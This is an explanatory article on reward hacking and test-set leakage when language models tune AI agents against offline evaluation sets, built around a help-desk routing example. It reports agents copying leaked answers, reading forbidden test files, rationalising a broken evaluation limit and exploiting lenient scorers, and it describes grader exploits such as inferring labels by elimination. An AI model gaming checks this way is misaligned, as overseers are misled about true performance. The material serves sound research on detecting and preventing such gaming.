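# Reward hacking of an offline evaluation set when the optimiser can see its reference answers or scoring function

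## What does it mean for an agent to be tuned against an offline evaluation set?

Reward hacking of an offline evaluation set is a failure in the automatic improvement of AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a database, a search engine or a command line. Developers usually judge an agent by scoring its output on an offline evaluation set, which is a fixed collection of cases run outside live use. Some developers now also automate the improvement, using a second language model to study the results and rewrite the agent's instructions or code. The system keeps the rewrites that raise the score. Reward hacking occurs when a rewrite raises the score by exploiting how the scoring works, without making the agent better at its job. This is easiest when the system can read the correct answers or the scoring code.

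The target agent is the agent being improved. It consists of a language model and a harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code that determine what the model reads and what happens to its replies. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, usually stay fixed, so any improvement then has to come from changing the harness.

The example throughout is a help-desk agent that a company wants to send each customer message to one of four queues: billing, technical faults, account access or general questions. Staff have labelled 100 past messages with the right queue, and the first version of the agent gets 70 of them right. A set of 100 is not unusually small. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple cases from real failures. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on tuning systems in commercial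 use, describes ten sets of 9 to 100 cases.

### The tuning loop

1. The target agent runs on the cases with its current harness. The system stores an execution trace for each message, a step-by-step record of what the model read, wrote and did.
2. A scoring function turns each output into a number, here 1 for the right queue and 0 for a wrong one. The average over all messages is the aggregate score.
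3. The proposer, the language model that does the rewriting, reads some of this feedback and writes a new harness. It might notice that "I was charged twice and now I can't log in" went to account access, and add a rule that complaints about money go to billing first.
4. The target agent runs again with the new harness, and the scoring function scores the new outputs.
5. A fixed rule keeps or discards the new version, and the loop goes back to step 3 until the budget runs out.

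The proposer and the keep-or-discard rule together make up the optimiser. Optimisers differ in how much of the agent they may change. Some edit only the prompts, as in *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025). *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) lets the proposer edit a single skill file, a document of procedures and rules that the agent receives before it starts work. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) opens the whole program to editing. Unlike a prompt, a program can bypass the language model altogether. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined one such harness, tuned on simulated household tasks. It had grown from 66 lines of code to 503 and solved every task in the set without ever calling the model.

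The systems also differ in how they decide which changes to keep. Yang and colleagues accept an edit only if it strictly raises the score on a separate set of cases. Wahi's system also keeps a change that leaves the pass rate the same, if it passes several other checks. Lee and colleagues store every version that runs and choose among them at the end. Under all of these rules, a version survives because of its score, regardless of how it got that score.

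### Answers, scoring and the three sets

Agrawal and colleagues write each case as a pair $(x, m)$, where $x$ is the input and $m$ is the reference data the evaluator needs to judge the output, such as a correct answer, a grading rubric or a set of software tests. The scoring function takes the agent's output and $m$ and returns a number between 0 and 1. For the help desk, $x$ is the message, $m$ is the queue that staff wrote down, and the scoring function checks whether the agent's queue matches $m$.

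Most tasks are harder to score. Anthropic sorts scoring functions into code, language models and people. Code is fast and repeatable, but it can mark a good answer wrong because nobody anticipated its form. A language model used as the scoring function, called an LLM judge, can score free text, but its verdicts vary and need checking against human ones. Human scores are the standard for checking the other two, but people are too slow for a loop that may score dozens of versions. A single case can be scored by more than one method. In Wahi's contract-review sets, code checks whether the agent correctly called a clause a violation and measures how far its quotation overlaps the reviewer's, while an LLM judge decides whether its explanation matches the reviewer's.

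The cases themselves fall into sets according to the influence they have. The proposer may study results on the search set while it works, which makes it the counterpart of training data. A validation set serves only for choosing between versions. A test set influences no choice at all, and the developer scores it once, at the end; another name for it is held-out data. Yang and colleagues write the scheme in symbols. The search set $D_{\rm tr}$ yields a collection of candidate skill files $C(D_{\rm tr})$, the validation set $D_{\rm sel}$ picks one of them,

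$$s^\star = \arg\max_{s \in C(D_{\rm tr})} \frac{1}{|D_{\rm sel}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\rm sel}} r(s),$$

where $r(s)$ is the score on case $x$ with skill file $s$, and the average score of $s^\star$ on the test set is the result they report.

Researchers don't always follow these definitions strictly. In GEPA, the scores of individual validation cases also determine which prompts the proposer works on next, so the validation set affects the search as well as the final choice. Some studies have had no separate test set at all. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* that earlier work on evolving harnesses used the same benchmarks for feedback and for final results. Part of the reason is that every case set aside is one fewer to learn from. Wahi split a set of 100 cases into 81 for tuning and 19 held out, so a single held-out case moves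 the score by more than five percentage points. The help-desk company likewise has to choose between tuning on all 100 messages and having none left for testing, holding some out, or paying staff to label more.

### Measured score and true performance

Two quantities matter for the company. One is the measured score of a harness $H$ on its $n$ labelled messages,

$$\hat S(H) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat r(x_i, H),$$

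where $\hat r$ is the scoring function's verdict on message $x_i$. The other is the expected performance on messages that customers have yet to send,

$$S(H) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal D}\; r(x, H),$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the stream of future messages and $r$ records whether the agent really did the job. The hat on $\hat r$ marks a distinction that Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, draws between the reward that developers intend and the proxy they can compute. The subject here is the difference, $G(H) = \hat S(H) - S(H)$.

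Adding and subtracting the average verdict that the scoring function would give on new messages splits the difference into two parts:

$$G(H) = \Big(\hat S(H) - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal D}\,\hat r(x,H)\Big) + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal D}\big(\hat r(x,H) - r(x,H)\big).$$

The left-hand part, the case error, exists because 100 messages are only a sample of all messages. The right-hand part, the scoring error, exists because the scoring function can be wrong about what counts as a good output, and it would remain even with a million messages.

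If somebody wrote the harness without looking at the 100 messages, the case error is as likely to raise its score as to lower it. An agent that would get 80% of new messages right typically scores about four points above or below that on a random 100. Tuning makes the error tend upward, because the loop returns the version with the highest measured score, and among versions of similar quality that is the one whose score the 100 messages happened to raise most. Some upward error therefore appears even when the proposer is well behaved.

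A positive gap alone does not show that the tuning is at fault. In an example from Wahi's framework paper, the scoring function adds a constant to the true reward, so every score is wrong but the versions are still ranked correctly, and the loop loses nothing. Wahi therefore suggests also reporting the gap's growth since the starting version, $G(H) - G(H_0)$, alongside the score and the true reward. Subtracting the true reward from the score makes sense only where they share a scale, as they do at the help desk, where both are shares of messages.

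Nobody can compute $S(H)$ directly. A test set gives an estimate, but usually with the same scoring function, so it exposes the case error but not the scoring error.

### Overfitting and reward hacking

Overfitting is a gain on the tuning cases that does not carry over to new cases. Reward hacking is raising the score by exploiting how it is measured instead of doing the task better. The two often occur together, but Wahi's field report describes a case of each on its own.

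Wahi tuned the prompt of an LLM judge that rates code quality, and the prompt overfitted the tuning examples without any hacking. The judge's ratings exactly matched the reference ratings 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used for tuning, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54. If the 54 include the 15, as Wahi's description of the data suggests, the match rate on the directories outside the tuning set was only about 41%. The size of the drop is less certain than the drop itself, because senior engineers rated the 15 directories and a calibrated model rated the other 39.

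An optimiser can also hack an evaluation set without overfitting to it. One working on a contract-review agent found that the LLM judge favoured explanations containing certain stock terms, so it changed the agent's prompt to open every explanation with a preamble full of them. The share of explanations that the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not improve. These figures come from single runs on sets of fewer than twenty cases, though results from repeat runs of an unchanged set typically differed by at most one case. The preamble is unrelated to any particular contract, so it should raise the same judge's pass rate just as much on new contracts, and a test set would have shown the improvement too.

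Copying answers exploits the measurement and produces a gain that cannot carry over, because a new case comes without its answer. Wahi's early agents could open files in their working folders that held results from previous evaluations, including the expected answers. On a set of 47 contract cases, the agents that found these files scored 47 out of 47. Without the files and tools, the same agent scored 68.1%. The proposer can also copy the answers into the harness. At the help desk, a harness with a table of the 100 messages and their queues would score 100% but treat the next customer exactly as the old version did.

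Other papers draw the line between overfitting and reward hacking differently. *SpecBench* (2026), a study of coding agents, counts a run as reward hacking when it improves a public metric without improving a private one, a definition that also covers honest overfitting. Ding and colleagues instead classify shortcuts as overfitting. Their clearest example is LiveMath, a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark. In 21 of its 35 search questions, one option states that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proved, and this option is right all 21 times. Three different tuning systems learned to pick it. The test set has the same pattern, and one tuned harness got all 53 questions with that option right and 22 of the other 71. Whether this is overfitting depends on where the new cases come from, because the gain carries over to more LiveMath questions but disappears on mathematics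 from other sources. The distinction is worth keeping because fresh cases fix overfitting but don't correct a judge that favours stock phrases.

### What the optimiser can see

*VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) calls the part of a tuning system that controls what the proposer receives the "observation interface". Four kinds of information can pass through it, and the help desk example shows roughly how much each reveals.

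The proposer learns most from the reference answers, because with the 100 labels it can write the look-up table in one step. Showing it the answers for the search set is still common and often useful, since a proposer learns more from seeing the right queue than from seeing only that an answer was wrong. This is harmful when the developer also uses the same cases to choose a version or to produce the reported score.

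A proposer that sees the scoring code can learn how to pass without knowing any answers. For example, if the help desk's code marks a reply as right whenever it contains the correct queue's name, the proposer can make the agent reply with all four queue names, and every message will pass, old or new. In software tasks, the scoring code often contains the answers as well, because tests include the expected output.

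Per-item feedback is the result for each case separately, with or without the agent's output and trace. It helps diagnose failures, and Lee and colleagues found that their proposer did far better with full traces than with scores alone. However, an optimiser can also use it to work out the reference answers by elimination. Suppose the agent must sort messages into billing, technical faults, account access and general questions. A harness that sends every message to billing passes on exactly the billing messages. Two more runs, one for technical faults and one for account access, reveal the remaining labels, because any message that fails all three runs must be a general question.

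The aggregate score reveals the least. In the help desk example, it has 101 possible values, so it carries less than 7 bits of information, compared with up to 100 bits for a run with a pass or fail on each message and 200 bits for the full list of labels. But an optimiser can still use it. SkillOpt's proposer never reads the validation cases, but after a rejected edit it receives the drop in validation score and uses it to write the next edit.

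## Why does model training keep test data away from the optimiser, and does the rule carry over to agents?

Keeping test data away from the optimiser is an old rule in machine learning. It comes from training model weights, where the optimiser is a fixed algorithm and developers decide exactly which data reach it. The statistical argument for the rule applies to anything developers tune by score, including a harness. But some safeguards that enforce the rule in training have no counterpart when the optimiser is a language model with tools.

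### The practice in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues training an existing language model on examples of one kind of task. If the help-desk company fine-tuned its model instead of rewriting the harness, it would split the labelled messages into training, validation and test sets.

The training set supplies the gradients. A program called the data loader gives the optimiser a small batch of messages with their queues, and a loss function measures how far the model's predictions are from the right answers. The gradient describes how the loss changes with each weight, and the optimiser moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

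$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta_t; B_t).$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps, $B_t$ for the batch, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the step size. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set.

A model can keep lowering its training loss by memorising examples. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on fine-tuning an open language model, the training loss dropped at the start of each new epoch, when the model began seeing the same data again, and ended at 0.34 after three epochs. Scores on held-out benchmarks had already levelled off within the first epoch. Developers therefore track the loss on the validation set and stop training when it no longer falls, which they call early stopping. They also use this set to choose settings such as the learning rate. They evaluate only the finished model on the test set, and do so once.

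Test items can also get into the training data by accident, so developers search for them and delete the matches. The *Rufus-Air* recipe takes about 20 eight-word phrases from each benchmark item and drops any training conversation that contains at least half of the phrases from one item. Matching by phrase misses items that somebody has paraphrased or translated, as *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, acknowledges. The pipeline in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) adds a language model that judges a shortlist of suspicious samples. The pipeline removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the data it checked, but they matched 6.0% of the benchmark questions. Contamination inflates the final score, and it may also lead developers to choose a worse version of the model, because they use the same benchmarks to compare saved versions.

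### Why choosing by score inflates the score

A score is an unbiased estimate only if the cases played no part in choosing what the developer scores. When a loop keeps the highest-scoring of several harnesses, the case error therefore tends upward. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, derives the bias from the fact that the maximum is a convex function:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k \hat S(H_k)\big] \;\ge\; \max_k \mathbb{E}\big[\hat S(H_k)\big].$$

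Suppose the company has 20 versions of its agent, and each would send 60% of new messages to the right queue. On 100 messages, the score of a single version has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/100}$, or 4.9 percentage points. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best version will show about

$$60\% + 1.87 \times 4.9\% \approx 69\%.$$

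On 1,000 messages the standard error shrinks to 1.5 points and the best version scores about 63%. In both cases all 20 versions are equally good and nobody has cheated. With 100 messages, the company would announce a nine-point gain, but its customers would see no improvement. If it then scored the winner on 100 fresh messages, it would get 60% on average, give or take five points. The number of versions matters less than the number of messages. On 100 messages, the best of five versions would score about 66% and the best of a hundred about 72%.

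The calculation assumes that the versions make independent errors. Real versions are rewrites of one another and fail on many of the same messages, so their scores move together and the best one stands out less. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives this as one reason why years of reuse have harmed popular benchmarks less than worst-case theory predicts. The calculation also assumes that all 20 versions exist before anyone sees a score. In a tuning loop, each version depends on earlier scores, so the usual statistical guarantees no longer hold. However, Allouah and Duchi (2026) note in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that a study of over a hundred machine-learning competitions found little severe overfitting from ordinary use.

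Agent developers often work with fewer than 100 cases, where the effect is larger. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured it with small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round the model wrote four new instructions, and the loop adopted the best one if it beat the current instruction on a selection set. The researchers measured real accuracy on another 600 items. In the main experiment the model learned from failures in a separate pool and never read the selection items, so it could not copy their answers. The final selection score was still too high. With 16 selection items it overstated the real accuracy by between 13 and 20 points, and with 256 items the excess shrank to between 1 and 5 points.

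An optimisation loop can report a large gain when it has made no progress. When Hu and Tang started a newer model from an instruction that was already good, loops with 16 selection items reported a gain of 14.1 points on Banking77, a set of customer messages to a bank that the model must sort by intent, but the real gain was 0.0. Stricter rules for accepting a change did not reliably improve the final instructions. Scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 untouched items removed the average bias in the reported gains, though a single estimate was still off by about six points.

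### Prompt tuning and the test set

Early work on automatic prompt tuning did not always set cases aside. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) introduced OPRO, in which a language model reads earlier prompts with their scores and writes better ones. By default it used no validation set, on the argument that if every prompt overfits to a similar extent, the one with the highest training score is still the best. In two trials with a validation set, validation accuracy rose and fell with training accuracy, but training accuracy was often 5% to 20% higher than test accuracy. *Learning from Contrastive Prompts* (2024) also used no validation set by default, after a similar check. The argument reasonably supports choosing a prompt by its training score, but it does not support reporting that score as the result.

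Some later systems follow the fine-tuning rule closely. *BT-APE* (2026), a prompt tuner for classifying software requirements, draws its feedback from 30% of the cases and chooses prompts on another 30%. It tests the final prompt once, on the remaining 40%. *HarnessEvolve* (2026) applies early stopping to a whole harness, ending the loop when validation accuracy has not improved for a set number of epochs.

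People who tune prompts by hand face the same problem. Silver (2026), in *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful*, objects to researchers who see a disappointing test result, reword the prompt and run the test again. This tunes the prompt on the test set, and it is harder to police than tuning numerical settings because wording can vary without limit. Researchers usually publish their prompts so that reviewers can look for signs of this, but Silver doubts that reviewers can find them. To show this, Silver reworded a prompt until GPT-4.1 solved 80% of ten planning tasks, then reworded it in the opposite direction until the model solved 30%. The 80% prompt asks the model to narrate a story and the 30% prompt asks for step-by-step planning, but a reader could not tell from the wording which one scored higher.

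The selection effect may account for much of that difference. If Silver had tried 20 prompts that each solved half of all such tasks, the best would be expected to score nearly 80% on ten tasks and the worst a little over 20%. The demonstration is therefore weak evidence about whether the story prompt is better, but it supports Silver's point that readers can't tell from a published prompt how much searching produced it. Silver recommends tuning on a validation set, reporting how the tuning went, and using benchmarks whose test sets are truly hidden.

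### Matching the parts

Fine-tuning and agent tuning have similar parts, and some systems copy the training procedure deliberately.

| Fine-tuning | Agent tuning |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Harness |
| Batch of training examples | Execution traces from a batch of search cases |
| Gradient step | Edit written by the proposer |
| Learning rate | Limit on the number of edits per step |
| Early stopping on validation loss | Choice of version by validation score |
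| Deletion of test items from the training data | Check of each edit for copied cases |
| Test set, scored once | Test set, scored once |

Yang and colleagues use most of these parts in SkillOpt. In the standard setting, the target agent attempts 40 search cases per step, the proposer may make at most four edits, and the loop passes through the search set four times. The limit on edits seems to help, since without it test scores fell from 87.1% to 84.6% on a question-answering benchmark and from 61.3% to 57.3% on LiveMath.

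A proposer's edit still behaves differently from a gradient step. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a prompt tuner wrong reference answers, which should ruin gradient training, and found no significant loss of accuracy. They also ran the tuner for ten epochs on 30 questions, enough for a model in training to start memorising, but training accuracy stayed about the same after the first epoch. Their explanation is that the edits mostly fixed the answer format and gave general advice, and seldom used anything specific to one question.

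The same study also found a shortcut in a set of logic puzzles. The correct answer is occasionally "unknown", but the model gave that answer too often. One of the most successful prompts raised the score by falsely telling the model that the puzzles always have definite answers. As on LiveMath, the prompt used a regularity in the case set without storing any single answer.

### Training weights, selecting outputs and editing text

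Wahi's framework paper on reward hacking compares three ways of raising a score: training the weights, having the model write several answers to each request and returning the one with the highest score (best-of-n), and revising lasting text such as instructions, examples and memory. All three can exploit the same mistake in the scoring function, even though a few lines of prompt look like a smaller change than a new set of weights. If the function favours long answers, training makes the model wordier, best-of-n picks the longest candidate, and the proposer adds an instruction to elaborate.

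Wahi measures the size of a change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $d$, which is zero when the new system gives each answer as often as the old one and grows as they diverge. Let $g$ be the average amount by which the scoring function overrates a system. If the overrating of any single answer always lies within a range of width $M$, then

$$|g_{\text{new}} - g_{\text{old}}| \le M\sqrt{d/2}.$$

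A small change in behaviour can thus add only a limited scoring error. A large change may add more, but one of Wahi's examples shows that it need not. An agent has three possible answers, all worthless, and gives each a third of the time. The scoring function wrongly gives full marks to the second answer, so the agent's average score is 0.33. If the agent instead gives the first answer 70% of the time and each of the others 15%, the divergence is 0.280 and the score falls to 0.15. If it gives the second answer 40% of the time and the third correspondingly less, the divergence is only 0.013, but the score rises to 0.40. The smaller change does more hacking because the agent gives the wrongly scored answer more often.

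Best-of-n has a known bound on divergence, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 2.05 for 20 candidates. Capping a prompt's length or the number of edits gives no such bound, because a one-line instruction can change every answer. SkillOpt's edit limit therefore acts as a learning rate for the text, but it does not bound how far the agent's behaviour moves.

Wahi also works through a model with five possible outputs and a simple mathematical stand-in for prompt tuning. When the scoring function overrated a poor output that was already common, the stand-in lowered the true reward from 0.31 to 0.04 while the score reached 0.87. When it overrated poor outputs that were rare, the stand-in did fairly well, with a final true reward of 0.60. Best-of-n peaked at 0.68 in that case, then fell towards 0.10 as the number of candidates grew. Wahi chose the probabilities and ran no language model, so the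 results show what can happen but not how often. They do undermine any fixed ranking of the three methods by safety.

Held-out data can leak to the optimiser under all three methods. In weight training, it can leak through the training data, the choice of which saved version to use, or developers' repeated decisions. With best-of-n, developers may tune the selection procedure on the benchmark they report. In prompt tuning, cases, expected answers and detailed criticism can enter the prompt almost word for word. However, Wahi's comparison assumes that the agent's tools and permissions stay the same, so it does not fully cover an agent that gains access to an answer file or tampers with the scoring function.

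### Where agent tuning departs from fine-tuning

Agent developers usually have far fewer cases than are used in fine-tuning, which often takes thousands of examples. SkillOpt's search sets for two of its benchmarks contained 35 and 39 items. With so few cases, choosing between versions is unreliable even without reward hacking. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), a study of checking claims against evidence, two prompts both scored 16 out of 24 on the development set, but their scores on 120 held-out cases differed by more than eight points. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which tuned judges of clinical notes, gains of five to seven points on 20 consultations disappeared on 47 held-out ones. A gain can also be real but smaller than it looked. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) tuned on 24 validation tasks and still found an improvement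 from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 test tasks that shared no topics with them.

A text edit can also store an answer word for word. In fine-tuning, memorisation usually builds up as the model trains repeatedly on the same examples, and developers can watch for it in the validation loss. A proposer can add the help desk's look-up table in one edit. A table with only the opening words and queue of each message would take roughly 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and SkillOpt's finished skill files run from 300 to 2,000 tokens. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) raises the same concern about prompt tuners that are given every success and failure on their working set. However, people and programs can read text edits. *HarnessEvolve* has a separate agent inspect each edit for leaked data and reject it if it adds too many worked examples.

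The risk of tuning on test data depends partly on how much the tuned part can store. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that judges whether an agent has completed a task on a computer. Its last stage is a small statistical model that combines seven ratings into one score, and they fitted it on labels from the benchmarks they report. When they refitted it so that it never scored a case it had learned from, the results moved by at most 1.6 points. A harness can contain any text or code, so it can store far more individual answers than a model with seven inputs.

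A proposer may know a public benchmark before tuning begins. *K2-Horizon* lists several ways benchmark items enter training data: web pages quote them, developers build synthetic examples from them, and public datasets include them. A proposer trained on such data could write a remembered answer into the harness even if the developer has hidden the test set perfectly. When Wan and colleagues used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to tune their prompts, it scored the prompts against about 20 trajectories labelled by people and about 1,000 progress descriptions written by another model, never against the benchmark answers. This precaution controls what the proposer reads during tuning but cannot remove what it learned earlier. The risk is lower for the help-desk company because its messages are private.

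A larger difference is what each optimiser can access. Gradient descent receives only what the data loader gives it, so developers can enforce the rule by leaving the test set out of the loader. A proposer may have a command line, which makes every file it can open a possible source of test data. It may also learn from evaluation reports. *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door* (2026), an essay on a project to recognise songs in concert recordings, treats an agent that reads such a report and proposes the next version as part of the leak. The same project had split its data by pairs of performances, so one performance could appear in both a training pair and a held-out pair. The help desk would have the same problem if one customer sent two messages about the same fault and one went into the search set and the other into the test set.

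A proposer may also be able to change the scoring itself, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning the optimiser cannot edit the loss function. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) describes a task in which an agent rewrites a program that trains a small language model and prints the validation loss that determines the agent's score. The agent could lower the loss by changing the validation data instead of improving the training. The task rules therefore fix the validation data at exactly 10,485,760 tokens, and any program that alters them counts as a failure.

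## What happens when the reference answers are within reach?

Reference answers can inflate the score in two ways. The proposer can read them and write them into the harness, which gives them to the target agent in every later run. The target agent can also find them while working on a case, and the keep-or-discard rule then favours versions of the harness that make it look for them. Neither makes the agent better on new cases. Copied answers leave a trace in the harness text, but a harness that leads the agent to an answer file may look ordinary.

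### Copying answers and looking them up

Suppose the help-desk company keeps its 100 labelled messages in a spreadsheet next to the agent's code, because the scoring function needs the labels. A proposer with a command line can open the spreadsheet and write a look-up table for all 100 messages. It could also make smaller edits, such as pasting some of the messages into the prompt as examples of correct routing, or writing a rule that fits a single message. A reviewer might take a rule like "send refund requests for cancelled webinars to account access" for company policy. The first version of the agent gets 30 messages wrong, so storing the answers to ten of them raises the score from 70% to 80%, while customers notice no difference. Wahi regards examples as the place where memorised cases enter a prompt and limits them more strictly than other edits.

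Suppose the proposer never opens the spreadsheet, but the target agent can read files because it sometimes needs a customer's account record. The proposer writes two new versions. Version A has a better rule for messages that mention both a payment and a login problem, and it gets 74% of messages right, both in the evaluation set and in live use. Version B has no better rule, but it tells the agent to check all available records before choosing a queue. On half of the evaluation messages, the agent finds the spreadsheet and copies the label. Version B therefore scores about 85%, and the loop keeps it and discards A. In live use, new messages have no labels to copy, so version B gets only 70% right. The company has lost a real improvement even though the proposer was not trying to cheat.

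A short formula gives the size of the effect. If the agent would get a share $p$ of cases right on its own, and the leaked answer decides the output on a share $q$ of cases, whether or not they are hard, the expected score is

$$q + (1-q)\,p,$$

which is $q(1-p)$ above the honest score. For version B, that is $0.5 \times 0.3$, or 15 points. The gain is smaller than the share of cases on which the agent looked, because the agent would have solved many of them anyway.

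Edits like version B's occur in practice. Over roughly fifty iterations, the automatic checks in Wahi's tuning system stopped or reversed 13 changes, three of which told the target agent to read files or run commands. The proposer in that system had no tools and saw only the search cases, so it could write such an edit without access to any answers. It may not have been aiming at answers either, since reading more files is sensible advice for many agents.

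### A proposer with a rule against looking

VeRO, the tuning system of Ursekar and colleagues, normally blocks the proposer from test data. To test whether written rules would work as well, the researchers ran one experiment without the blocks. The proposer was Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the target agent answered multiple-choice science questions from GPQA Diamond. There were 98 training questions and 100 test questions, all with answers.

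The prompt forbade the proposer from looking at test questions or their labels, inspecting individual test results, or editing the evaluation code. It also limited the proposer to eight evaluations on the training questions. Nothing enforced these rules, and the proposer had an unrestricted command line. The prompt also asked it to write its own evaluation script and to measure the agent on the test set before and after tuning. That script had to load the test answers, and one more line of code would display them.

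After the run, another model, GPT-5.4, judged each of the proposer's 258 messages against a list of allowed and forbidden actions. It flagged ten violations, four of them involving test data. While waiting for an evaluation to finish, the proposer decided to "check the dataset structure". It printed the number of training and test questions and, in the same command, the first test question with its options, explanation and correct answer. The judge flagged both the command and its output. The other two flags came later, when the proposer inspected more test questions with their answers.

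The remaining six flags concern a single overrun. The proposer had run ten training evaluations in two rounds of five, but one version appeared in both rounds, so the runs covered nine different versions. When the proposer counted them, it reasoned that nine was within the limit of eight if the repeated version counted as shared. The judge flagged this message and five later ones that repeated the count.

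The ten flags amount to at most three looks at test data and one overrun. This was one run of one model, so it shows that a capable proposer can break a clear rule, but not how often proposers do so. It also doesn't show that looking raised the score. The judge also checked for hard-coded answers and flagged none. The first look seems to have been careless rather than strategic, since printing a sample is a normal first step with unfamiliar data. The motive makes little difference to a developer, because the answer was in the proposer's context while it wrote the edits that followed.

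In the same record, the proposer used the test set in a way that the judge's rules allowed. Two versions did about equally well on the training questions, and the proposer had already scored one of them at 62% on the test set. It decided to score the other on the test set too, to see whether it did better. This doesn't reveal any individual answer, but it turns the test set into a validation set.

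Ursekar and colleagues also note that VeRO does not yet guard against a proposer finding a public copy of a benchmark online and hard-coding its answers.

### Agents that found the answers while working

Wahi's contract-review agents scored 47 out of 47 when they could reach the stored answers, which they looked at on every case. In a clean workspace, they scored 68.1%. After reading the expected text for its case, one agent wrote in its recorded reasoning, "We will output this exact string." The agents revealed their cheating by passing a case that no agent could pass honestly.

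Wahi had also taken away the agents' tools in the clean runs. Agents sometimes got stuck in loops when their prompts still called for the missing tools, and Wahi needed two attempts to fix this. The missing tools may therefore account for a small part of the 31.9-point gap.

Wahi found the same pattern on six evaluation sets. Runs with leaked answers scored 100% on all six, while clean scores ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%. A tuning loop also stops improving anything once every version scores 100%, because its keep-or-discard rule can no longer separate good versions from bad ones.

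In Wahi's case, leftover files held the answers. Answers can also come with the task itself, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Arctic-SWE* when they audited a coding agent on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that asks an agent to repair a bug in a real software project. The working copy of the project includes its full version history, which contains the later change that fixed the bug. The fix is usually on the internet too. An agent that looks through the history, as programmers often do, can find the reference solution without breaking into anything.

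Liu and colleagues ran a Qwen3.8-27B agent on 60 trials with access to both the version history and the network, and found that it used a leaked fix in 19 of them. It took the fix from the version history in 17 trials and source code from the network in 7, with some overlap. The agent solved 39 of the 60 tasks (65.0%). With both sources closed, it solved 30 (50.0%), and the audit found no leaked fixes. The 15-point difference has a sampling error of about nine points, so its size is uncertain. The 19 trials are firmer evidence because they come from records of what the agent did.

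The formula fits these results well. Leaked fixes decided 19 of 60 trials (0.32), and the agent could solve half of the tasks on its own, so the expected gain is about 16 points. Liu and colleagues also cite an audit by the coding-tool company Cursor, which found that 63% of one leading model's successes on SWE-bench Pro relied on retrieving the fix. When Cursor closed the same two sources, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, a drop of 14.1 points, compared with the 14.8 the formula predicts. In both audits, leaks raised the score by much less than the share of tasks on which the agent used a leaked answer, so a modest gap between open and closed runs doesn't show that the agent seldom looks at the answers.

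### Is it enough to forbid looking?

Forbidding an agent to use the answers takes almost no effort, but an early result was discouraging. In June 2025, the evaluation organisation METR compared several wordings of a prompt. Reward hacking occurred in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer likely intended, according to figures reprinted in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026).

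Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, tested more recent models on 89 command-line tasks. They added a folder to each task containing the reference solution, the tests and a note describing the contents, and varied how much the prompt revealed about the folder. File-monitoring software recorded every time an agent opened one of the planted files, so the count did not depend on a judge. The count is a lower bound on cheating because the software could not detect shortcuts that avoided the folder.

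Each model attempted each task once at each of five levels of information. At the first level, the prompt had no warning. The second warned of an unspecified vulnerability, and the third warned of an information leak. The fourth told the agent not to access solution or test files, and the fifth named the folder and told the agent not to read it. The table gives the percentage of completed runs in which the agent opened the planted files.

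| Model | No warning | Possible vulnerability | Possible leak | No solution or test files | Named folder off limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

For four of the five models, each increase in the prompt's detail lowered the rate or left it about the same, and three of them never opened the folder when the prompt named it. The general warning roughly halved the rate for these four. The general warning did not help with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which still opened the files in 16.3% of runs when the prompt explicitly forbade it.

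Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic test, because developers can't name a weakness they don't know about. Tuning loops need both kinds of instruction. The help-desk company knows where its spreadsheet is, so it can forbid that file by name, and the two right-hand columns apply. Developers tend to overlook leaks like Wahi's stored results and the version histories in SWE-bench Pro, and for those the second and third columns are the better guide.

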